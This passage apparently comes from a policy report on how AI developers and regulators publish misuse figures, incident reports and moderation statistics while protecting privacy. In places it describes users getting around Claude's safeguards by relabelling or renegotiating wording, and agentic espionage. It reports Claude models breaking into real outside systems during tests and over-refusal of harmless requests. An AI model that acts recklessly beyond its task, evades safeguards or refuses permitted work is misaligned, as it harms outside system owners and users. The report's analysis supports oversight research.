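In the February report, OpenAI's investigators blacked out parts of the scammers' documents, including a list that identified victims, but left visible the exact sum demanded in one letter. A victim's spouse who had noticed a payment of that amount might recognize it, so rounding the sum would have been safer.

A report can also harm people who did nothing wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI named an institute that its banned accounts had promoted. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers listed by the institute say it falsely claimed them as affiliates. OpenAI's October report names a research centre with real employees in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that these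 employees had "no idea" they were working for a Russian operation. Naming the centre warns others who deal with it, but its employees may now have to explain themselves to future employers, though they can point to OpenAI's statement that they acted in good faith.

### Publishing patterns from 832 accounts

A developer can avoid most of these problems by combining many cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

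The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account used to build working malware could get a high score even if it had no known victim. Multiplying by zero harm would have given it a score of zero.

About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into, but those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. Security teams can learn from these findings which behaviour to look for, and the findings don't describe any particular intruder or victim.

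The analysis is less reliable as evidence of a trend. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding the riskier accounts, with no change in how well it found the others, that alone would explain the rise. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so attackers who left little evidence may be missing.

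Like other counts from live use, these figures don't show attackers where the monitor is weak. For example, techniques for attacking cloud services appear relatively rarely, but that doesn't necessarily mean the monitor misses them.

Patterns can also leave out what matters most about a case. Guru and colleagues single out the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It was dangerous because it had set up Claude to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. A table of techniques doesn't show this, so the researchers had to describe the case separately.

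### What Anthropic removed from the August data

Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers grouped summaries of Claude conversations, and some of the groups concerned misuse. It shared most of those groups because it thought the public should know about the misuse. It included descriptions of what users had attempted but withheld descriptions of how they got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which groups it had changed or removed, and why.

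| Study | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are upper limits on what the rule removed, because they count edited groups as well as deleted ones, and Anthropic also reviewed the groups for privacy and quality. The Oxford figure leaves out a question that Anthropic dropped because its wording had probably produced misleading answers. In the Stanford study, the affected groups were on average more than twice as large as the rest, so counting only groups would understate how much the researchers lost.

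The rule works well when the aim and the method are separate. "Users asked for emails impersonating a tax office" describes an aim, and readers can learn from it without learning how to get such an email. In other cases, it is harder to apply:

- **A cover story.** If users asked for forbidden information as part of a novel, the novel is both what they requested and how they tried to get it. Saying that they "used fictional settings" reveals little, because the idea is well known. Quoting the setting that worked would reveal much more.
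- **A failed attempt.** If the model refused every version of a request, nobody got around anything, so the rule would let Anthropic describe all of them. But an attacker could then skip the versions that failed.
- **A successful request.** "Users obtained working scam scripts in one particular language" contains no method, but it shows where the safeguards are weak.
- **Another company's defences.** Users who want help avoiding a bank's fraud checks are trying to get around a safeguard, but not Anthropic's. The rule as stated would allow a detailed description that could harm the bank.

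A better test would be whether a description saves an attacker work. Under this test, a report could mention in general terms that someone used a fictional framing, but it would leave out a list of the wordings that failed. The result could change over time, because describing a method that no longer works wouldn't save an attacker any work.

Anthropic was less strict a month later. Its threat report describes in general terms how users got around safeguards, such as by relabelling a politically biased scoring system with neutral language or negotiating milder wording after a refusal. The difference may be reasonable, because the threat report covers particular accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, while a group in the August data might describe a method many people were still using.

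### The complaint that a report said too little

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Some security researchers objected that they couldn't act on the report. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own records. He expected existing security tools to detect the openly available software the attackers had used.

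Indicators would have let outsiders check part of Anthropic's account. Checking was needed, since Anthropic had to correct its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second.

Indicators such as malware fingerprints might have done less to stop further attacks. In a Russian espionage case from the September 2026 report, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. A fingerprint of the old version would soon have been useless. The attackers would also have learned little from its publication, because they were already checking for detection.

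Anthropic included indicators for many of the September cases. For a network of about 70 fake news sites, it published a sample and made the full list available separately. This is a sensible compromise when a full list would help investigators much more than the general public. Publishers still need to check indicators before releasing them, because an internet address may belong to an innocent company whose computer the attackers had taken over.

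Even with the extra detail, an X user quoted in The National (2026) complained that Anthropic's claims couldn't be verified. One post is weak evidence of wider opinion, but the complaint is partly right. Outsiders can use an indicator to confirm that an attack took place, but only Anthropic can see what Claude contributed.

### Citizen Lab's proposals

Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, welcomed the detail in Anthropic's September report but wanted companies to do more for the people under surveillance. The anoni.net community's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarizes the proposals they published on October 12, 2026.

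The researchers want AI companies to treat governments' harassment of critics abroad as a separate category of misuse. They suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI come across similar operations, but nobody outside the companies can tell without standardized reports. They also want companies to preserve evidence and warn the people affected.

Google and Apple warn users when they believe a state has targeted them. This is harder for an AI developer, because the target may never have used its product. The developer may know a dissident only as a name in someone else's prompt and have no contact details. The researchers therefore propose warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand.

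In its summary of how it responded to the surveillance cases, Anthropic says it shared information with industry partners and authorities where appropriate, but it doesn't mention warning the targets. In one case, a police academy student got Claude to write guidance naming ten Chinese citizens for "control", which can include coercive questioning and close monitoring. Those ten people had more use for a warning than most readers of the report. But the Chinese authorities might see a message from a US company, and receiving one could put the ten in more danger.

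A warning to a community avoids that problem. For example, a developer could tell Uyghur organizations abroad that strangers were writing to people in Syria in fluent Arabic and offering money for information. People would know what to watch for, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal whose names it had seen. But nobody would learn that they personally were a target. If the developer has a safe way to reach a target, such as through a group they already trust, it could also warn them individually.

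The companies' stated reasons for publishing support this proposal. Anthropic hopes its report will help other developers recognize similar misuse and give governments and civil society a clearer view of it. OpenAI says it shares its findings so that the industry and wider society can identify and avoid such threats. By November 8, the anoni.net community had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI to the proposals.

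### What each date in an incident reveals

An incident has at least five important dates. In the invented example below, an intruder uses a developer's model to steal data from a company.

| Date | Event | What the public learns | What the victim learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Start | How long it lasted | Which records to search | Little without the next date |
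| May 12 | Detection | How long the developer took to notice | How long the intruder went unnoticed | They might have about 70 days |
| May 13 | Containment | How fast the developer reacted | When the theft stopped | How quickly a ban follows detection |
| June 2 | Fix | Whether it could happen again | Whether it is still at risk | Whether the method still works |
| July 20 | Publication | How long the developer waited | Nothing new, if the developer has already warned it | That others now know the method |

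The 70 days between start and detection are the most useful figure for an attacker. The developer could tell the public that detection took "between one and three months" and privately give the victim the exact dates, which it needs to search its records. Other readers mostly want to know whether the delay was days or months.

"Detection" can also mean either the day staff first noticed signs of an incident or the day they understood them. When OpenAI's own models got onto the internet during training, a team noticed the models' messages as early as May but didn't understand them. A developer could make itself look faster by counting from the later date. It should give both dates, because the time between them shows whether staff recognized a warning when they first saw it.

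In the November 2025 espionage case, Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying affected organizations. It published its account on November 13, about two months after detecting the activity and weeks after notifying the victims.

### Publishing after a fix

In software, a deadline often limits how long the details of a flaw stay secret. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 the team also began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker. These announcements name the maker and product but leave out technical details that attackers could use.

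Anthropic's test incidents show how this could work for AI. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment.

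The configuration mistake is like an ordinary software flaw. Once Anthropic had disconnected the tests from the internet, an attacker could gain nothing from reading about the mistake, but other developers could check their own tests for it. Publishing exact dates would also do little harm, because how quickly Anthropic noticed a problem in its own tests reveals little about how quickly it would catch a customer misusing Claude.

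The models' behaviour is harder to fix. An attacker might conclude that a model is more likely to break into a system if the system appears to be simulated. More training may make this less likely but can't rule it out. As with a weak monitor, waiting for a complete fix could delay publication forever, which a fixed deadline would prevent. After 90 days, the developer could describe the behaviour in general terms, without the instructions that produced it, even if its work was unfinished. The law may require the developer to tell a regulator much sooner, but that report doesn't have to become public at once.

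The people affected can't wait 90 days. The owners of the systems need to know as soon as the developer does, so they can look for damage. Anyone who might have installed the malicious package needs to know its name and exactly when it was available. The developer may not know who these people are, so it has to publish those details immediately, even if the rest of the account comes later.

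## What do laws require to be published, and what do they let developers withhold?

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report their most serious incidents to the state, but the public will see only an anonymized summary. The EU requires detailed public tables of routine moderation, while incident reports go to regulators confidentially. These laws let whoever publishes the figures make most of the decisions about how to protect the people counted in them.

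### California's incident reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

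Four kinds of event count as critical:

- Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
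- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Hardly any of the misuse in developers' half-yearly figures meets this standard. Romance scams and banned accounts don't. Even the four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests probably don't, since they apparently injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

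SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish refusal rates, detection rates or numbers of bans either. They must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that information was removed, as they can in Anthropic's redacted risk report.

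The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature said releasing them could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. It didn't cite user privacy or developers' reputations as reasons. Cal OES and the attorney general may share the reports with lawmakers, the governor, state agencies and the federal government after weighing the same four kinds of risk that justify redactions.

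From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. CalMatters (2025) expects the public won't learn which models were involved.

No report has appeared yet. The state's tracker, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date and lists no filing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for submitting incidents but doesn't explain how the office will anonymize them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says the handling of incident information is one of the early choices that will shape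 how California manages AI risks for years.

### Three incidents and five developers

Suppose the law covers five large developers, and they report three incidents in a year. Five is a realistic number, since McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names four companies as examples: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

Cal OES's form has fields for the date of each incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's own internal use of a model. In this invented report, the office has removed the names and replaced each date with a season.

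| Season | Type of incident | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Loss of control of a model, one person injured | Yes |
| Summer | Model deceived its developer | No |
| Autumn | Theft of model weights, one person injured | No |

A reader with no other information has a one in five chance of guessing which developer a line describes. But if one of the five told its customers in October that hackers had entered its systems, the autumn line is probably about that company. Its customers would then learn that the hackers took the model and that somebody was hurt.

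The spring line could also identify a person. Someone injured while a developer was using its own model internally was probably an employee or contractor. Their colleagues would recognize the case, and outsiders could identify them from a local news story about an accident at one of the five companies.

Developers' own statements can further narrow down which of them had the incidents. If three of the five announce that they had no critical incidents that year, all three lines must belong to the other two. Readers can work this out without anyone breaching confidentiality, just as they could draw conclusions when Reddit dropped its statement about national security letters.

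The office could publish only the total, 3. This would protect the people and companies much better, but legislators couldn't tell whether an incident was a theft or a model deceiving its developer. If the office waited until it had ten incidents, it would publish its first figure after more than three years. Even ten might not be enough, because they could all come from one company. The office would have to set a minimum number of developers instead of incidents, and there are only five developers.

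Adding noise doesn't help with numbers this small. The ±6 error that protects one account in a misuse table is twice as large as a count of 3. To protect a developer that might be responsible for all three incidents, the office would need three times as much noise, or an error of ±18.

SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized", so it's unclear whether the office has to hide the identities of companies or only those of people. If the word refers only to people, the office could name the developer in the summer case, where nobody was hurt, unless one of the four exclusions applied. A company's name isn't a trade secret in itself, and Anthropic has already publicly acknowledged its own test incidents. If the word covers companies too, the office can publish very little about each incident.

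Developers initially decide whether an event meets the definition of an incident, so a company that expects bad publicity from being named might decide that doubtful cases don't qualify. But keeping names secret stops customers from avoiding a developer with repeated incidents.

The office's task would be easier if it received more reports. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the office received 60 reports a year, it could group them into a few broad types of at least ten incidents each and leave out the seasons. It would still have to check that no type came entirely from one developer. These are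 proposals, so the first report will follow the narrow definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's model, but they shorten the deadline for reporting an incident and delay the first public summary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
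| Can the public request the reports? | No | No | No |
| First anonymized summary | January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
| Published audit | None | None | Yearly summary and redacted report, from 2028 |

New York's summary must leave out the same four kinds of information as California's. Under *Section 1422* (2026), the summary goes to the governor and certain legislators, but it doesn't have to be posted online. If the state passes an incident report to another government body, the report remains exempt from public-records requests.

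New York opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal requires a login and that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company. Until the state publishes the list, readers won't know exactly how many developers a total covers. This protects the companies a little, but outsiders can guess most of the names from the computing and revenue thresholds.

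Illinois, unlike the other two states, will give the public the results of audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may stop the auditor from copying them or taking notes.

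The audit report must list everyone who worked on it. Developers may redact information on the same grounds as in California, and also to comply with other laws, but none of these grounds specifically covers the privacy of the people listed. A developer that wanted to remove their names would have to rely on another law or argue that naming them endangered security or public safety.

The three states may describe the same events. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to the other two, and none of the reporting rules limits incidents to those that happen within the state. If there is only one incident in 2027, and California publishes its type while New York publishes its season, anyone who reads both summaries learns both facts, even though each state withheld one. The agencies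 could prevent this by agreeing on what to leave out, but their reporting rules don't require them to.

### Counting referrals to crisis services

California will also publish figures on how many times companion chatbot operators refer users to crisis services. Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers these chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. From July 1, 2027, each operator must give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of these referrals and describe its procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The report can't contain identifiers or personal information about users, and the office must post data from it online.

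SB 243 sets no minimum count below which a company can report "fewer than ten" instead of the exact number, so a small operator's report could expose a user. Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot for 300 students at one university and reports a single referral. The report contains no personal information in the ordinary sense, but a student who knows that a friend was using the chatbot during a bad winter might guess who was referred. A large operator's figure, such as 40,000 referrals, identifies nobody.

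The figure is also hard to interpret because it counts referrals rather than people, and it could rise because of more distress, more users or more sensitive detection. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't specify which methods, so two companies with similar users could report very different totals.

Descriptions of procedures carry a different risk, because a list of trigger phrases could help a user avoid a referral. A general statement that software looks for signs of suicidal intent would help such a user little, and operators can satisfy the law without publishing the list.

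### Europe's moderation tables

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires far more numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic now complete standard EU templates that break down their moderation by type of violation, detection method and action taken. The Act also requires indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a published detection rate.

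How much these reports reveal depends on which parts of a service the company treats as covered. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the first version of its video generator, Sora, but doesn't list its API. Anthropic's report covers only certain features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, and the company notes that the reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude. It also omits Anthropic's API, where Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about 11 times as often as on Claude.ai in the company's own tests. Microsoft leaves out even more because it holds that Bing's AI features don't generally carry out "content moderation".

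A figure can also mean less than it seems to. OpenAI reported receiving no orders from EU authorities in 2025, but this covers only orders that meet the DSA's definition. OpenAI reports government requests for user data separately, so European police forces may still have made such requests. OpenAI also sorts the notices it receives by what the sender alleged rather than what its reviewers found, so a count of notices about the protection of minors could include many that reviewers dismissed.

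According to its notes, OpenAI reports the median time it took to act on notices in each category, but writes "N/A" if there was only one notice, since the median would then be the exact time for that case. This small privacy protection doesn't cover categories with two notices. Their median is the average of the two times, so a person who sent one of the notices and knows how long it took can calculate the other time.

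The medians for broad categories can also mislead readers, because OpenAI takes the median of the subcategory medians without accounting for how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 900 notices and a median of one hour, while two others have five notices each and medians of 20 and 30 hours. OpenAI would report 20 hours for the category, though the typical notice took about one hour.

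Companies must keep the tables public for at least five years and may issue corrected versions. A correction can expose someone if a reader compares it with a saved copy of the earlier file, as with the reissued March table.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

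The Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and anything whose disclosure could harm public or national security. It doesn't require a yearly public summary like California's, so the public may learn about an incident only if the developer or a regulator chooses to disclose it.

The EU could probably publish such a summary more safely than California, because its lower reporting threshold should produce more reports, making each one harder to identify. In the EU, an incident can qualify if it leads, even indirectly, to serious harm to one person's health. California generally requires far greater harm, unless the developer has lost control of a model or someone has tampered with its weights.

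### Three tests for anonymous data

EU privacy law affects all these publications because it covers personal data but not anonymous data. Fritz and Pfleger (2026) point out that successfully anonymized information can be used and shared much more freely, but that inferences from aggregate figures may still reveal individuals. A developer that publishes a misuse table therefore needs to know whether the table is anonymous.

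The European Data Protection Board adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on July 7 and took comments until October 30, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports. The draft tests whether data isolates one person's record, whether it allows a link to other data about that person, and whether it supports a specific and meaningful inference about them. These tests could change in the final version.

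- **Isolation.** Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of a staff dataset without names. If only one person in it is a part-time director in the legal department within a certain salary band, the data fails.
- **Linkage.** A ban published with its exact date could fail if an internet provider's records show whose chatbot traffic stopped that day.
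- **Inference.** A table in which every flagged account in a small town was flagged for fraud could fail this test without singling out a record.

Data that passes all three tests can safely count as anonymous. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) explains that data failing one test may still be anonymous, but the publisher has to analyse it further. The publisher can assess each recipient separately or use a simplified approach, which may treat data as personal even when some recipients couldn't identify anyone.

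The simplified approach seems a better fit for public tables. A company can assess what researchers know when it sends data to a single group, but it can't choose who reads a table online. Those readers may include a user's employer or former partner.

The tests would flag the injured employee in the spring line of the invented California report, because colleagues could single that person out and link them to a news story. They wouldn't settle whether the office should name the developer, because EU privacy law protects people, not companies. A report could pass all three tests and still make it obvious which company had lost its model.

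### Who chooses the method?

| Law or guidance | Minimum group size | Precision | Method of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | None | Not specified | The state agency chooses how to anonymize and aggregate |
| SB 243 | None | Number of referrals | No identifiers or personal information |
| Digital Services Act | None for counts | Exact counts in standard categories | Left to the company |
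| AI Act | No public summary required | – | Confidentiality |
| EDPB draft | None in the three tests | Not specified | The publisher chooses, then tests the result |

US law shows that legislators can be more specific. It sets the ranges in which companies may report national security requests, which fixes the precision of every figure they publish. The Commerce Department's order on census data bans one method and makes another the default.

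A fixed rule would be particularly hard to write for incidents. A minimum count of ten would cause few problems for the DSA tables, where many categories are large, but it would probably leave California's report empty every year. Leaving the choice to the agency avoids that, but gives developers and the public very little certainty about what will be published. SB 53 doesn't clearly prevent Cal OES from publishing a single number in January, or from publishing the season and type of every incident and treating the result as anonymized.

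## Can outsiders tell whether the figures are true?

Developers count their own bans, refusals and police referrals, and outsiders rarely see the records behind the totals. Even an accurate total can mislead, because it depends on how hard the developer looked for misuse as well as on what users did.

### Why did Anthropic's bans rise eightfold?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. The table lists possible reasons for the rise in bans.

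| Possible cause | What would help to confirm it | What Anthropic gives with the figures |
|---|---|---|
| More misuse | Random samples of conversations from both periods | Nothing |
| More users | The number of active accounts in each period | Nothing |
| Better detection | The same test of the monitor in both periods | Nothing |
| Bulk fake accounts | The number of people or networks behind the bans | Nothing |
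| Changed rules | The grounds for a ban in each period | The same wording in January and July 2026 |

Anthropic widened its stated grounds for a ban before January 2026, so new wording can't explain the jump. But it might have started enforcing the wider rules more strictly afterwards.

Anthropic has described one case of bulk fake accounts elsewhere. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company accused three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Those accounts equal about 0.2% of the 11.4 million, so about 400 operations of that size would be needed to account for the increase.

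Users appealed about 3.6% of bans in the second half of 2025 and 3.5% in the first half of 2026. If nearly all the extra bans had hit fake accounts whose owners didn't appeal, the share would have fallen to about 0.5%. Either many of the extra bans hit people who wanted their accounts back, or the owners of fake accounts appeal too, possibly with a script.

It is also hard to tell how many of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000, or 0.4% of the total, but some people who lose an account unfairly never appeal. If the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

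Anthropic could better estimate how many accounts it wrongly banned by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If it checked 2,000 bans and found 40 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. That would mean between 160,000 and 300,000 wrongly banned accounts.

### Turning a count into an estimate

A count is more useful with a denominator, the total it was drawn from. OpenAI provides one for government requests, so readers can see how often it complied. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for account details and disclosed data in response to 146 (65%). It also received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 (83%).

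Dividing bans by the number of active accounts would show whether bans had grown faster than the user base, but a rising rate could still come from better monitoring.

Definitions also have to stay the same from one report to the next. When Anthropic switched from counting pieces of child-abuse content to counting reports, readers could no longer compare the two half-years. A developer that has to change a definition can publish one period's figures under both versions. It should do this only for large worldwide totals, because subtracting one version of a detailed table from the other could expose someone.

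To estimate how much misuse there was, the developer also needs to know how many flags were wrong and how many cases the monitor missed. In the invented example below, the developer reviews a random sample of flags and finds that 80% are correct. It then checks a random sample of 200,000 conversations that the monitor didn't flag.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
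| Flagged conversations | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Correct flags (80%) | 48,000 | 72,000 |
| Misuse found in the unflagged sample | 80 | 32 |
| Estimated cases missed | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Estimated total misuse | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| Detection rate | 55% | 82% |

The amount of misuse hasn't changed, but the monitor has become much better at finding it, so the number of flags rises by half. A report that gave only that number would make misuse seem to be growing quickly.

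The sample has to be large because misuse is rare. With 80 cases in the first sample, the number missed is probably between 32,000 and 50,000. If the developer had checked only 20,000 conversations, it would have found about eight cases, and the range would widen to between 17,000 and 79,000. Reviewers would also add about 10,000 cases to the estimate if they wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless conversations as misuse.

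This kind of check intrudes on users the developer has no reason to suspect. A model could read the conversations first and pass only the suspicious ones to staff, but the estimate would then leave out whatever the model missed.

Publishing the whole calculation also reveals the monitor's detection rate, which is riskiest to reveal when broken down by product or language. A developer therefore has a good reason to keep some of the evidence that would let outsiders check its claims from the general public.

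### Police referrals and mental-health estimates

OpenAI's figure of "over 200" police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 has no denominator. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million by October 2025. With that many users, the rate would be about one referral for every four million. Readers still can't tell whether that is too many or too few, because they don't know how many users were planning violence.

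A count of referrals also omits the ones OpenAI should have made. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April 2026 Altman apologized to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police to an account that OpenAI had banned the previous June. A table of statistics would have counted that account as a successful ban.

OpenAI could make the figure more informative by also publishing how many cases reach in-depth investigation, which it describes as the last stage before a referral. If staff referred 200 cases, that would be 80% of 250 investigations but only 1% of 20,000.

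The company could also review violent cases that the police brought to it first and report how many of those accounts its monitor had already flagged. This would give a rough idea of what the monitor misses, though it would leave out cases the police never learned of.

OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report might fill some of these gaps. Rijo reports that the first edition will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymized examples and unspecified "relevant data".

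A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to estimate how common a problem was instead of counting its own actions. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares in the next table. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
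| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Readers can't add the rows together, because one person can show several of these signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, asked clinicians to check its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It gives no sample size or margin of error.

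OpenAI acknowledges the main source of error, which is that false alarms can outnumber correct flags when the thing being looked for is rare. Traffic analysis has the same problem. Suppose 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged another 0.05%. It would flag 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, and most of them would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adjusted its estimates for this.

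Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate. That agreement rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.07% figure.

The referral count is probably more accurate than the estimates, since OpenAI only has to count its own referrals. But the public learns more from the estimates, because they describe users and not just the company's response to them. They also pose little privacy risk, since a percentage of hundreds of millions of people doesn't identify anyone.

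### Harmless requests that a model refuses

A refusal rate has a similar weakness, because a model can refuse more often without facing more misuse. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this applies even when a question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will also give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks. Both changes should increase refusals, or at least partial ones, even if users ask the same questions as before.

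Suppose two models each receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, or 1,989 requests in all. The second refuses 99.5% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or 50,945 in all. A reader who saw only the totals might think that the second model's users were about 26 times as likely to ask for something harmful. Publishing only the refusal rates for harmful requests would make the second model look slightly better and hide the fact that it refused nearly 50,000 harmless requests.

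A developer should therefore publish the share of harmless requests that it refuses beside the share of harmful ones. The rate for harmless requests depends heavily on which ones the developer counts. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% for one of its classifier systems came from a month of ordinary traffic, most of which was unrelated to any forbidden subject. A test using chemistry homework and crime fiction would probably give a much higher rate for the same system, and that rate would be more relevant to chemists and novelists.

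Someone also has to decide what counts as harmless. If a 16-year-old who hunts with a parent asks how to clean a rifle and ChatGPT refuses, it may have followed OpenAI's new rule correctly even though the request was harmless. A developer that counts only departures from its own rules as mistakes could make a rule much stricter without raising its published error rate, so it should also report how many people its model turns away by following the rule.

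This is one of the safer figures to publish because it covers large numbers of people and an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about what the monitor misses.

### Three outside studies of Claude

In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers study its usage data. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote the questions for Claude to answer and saw only the resulting categories and counts, not the conversations themselves.

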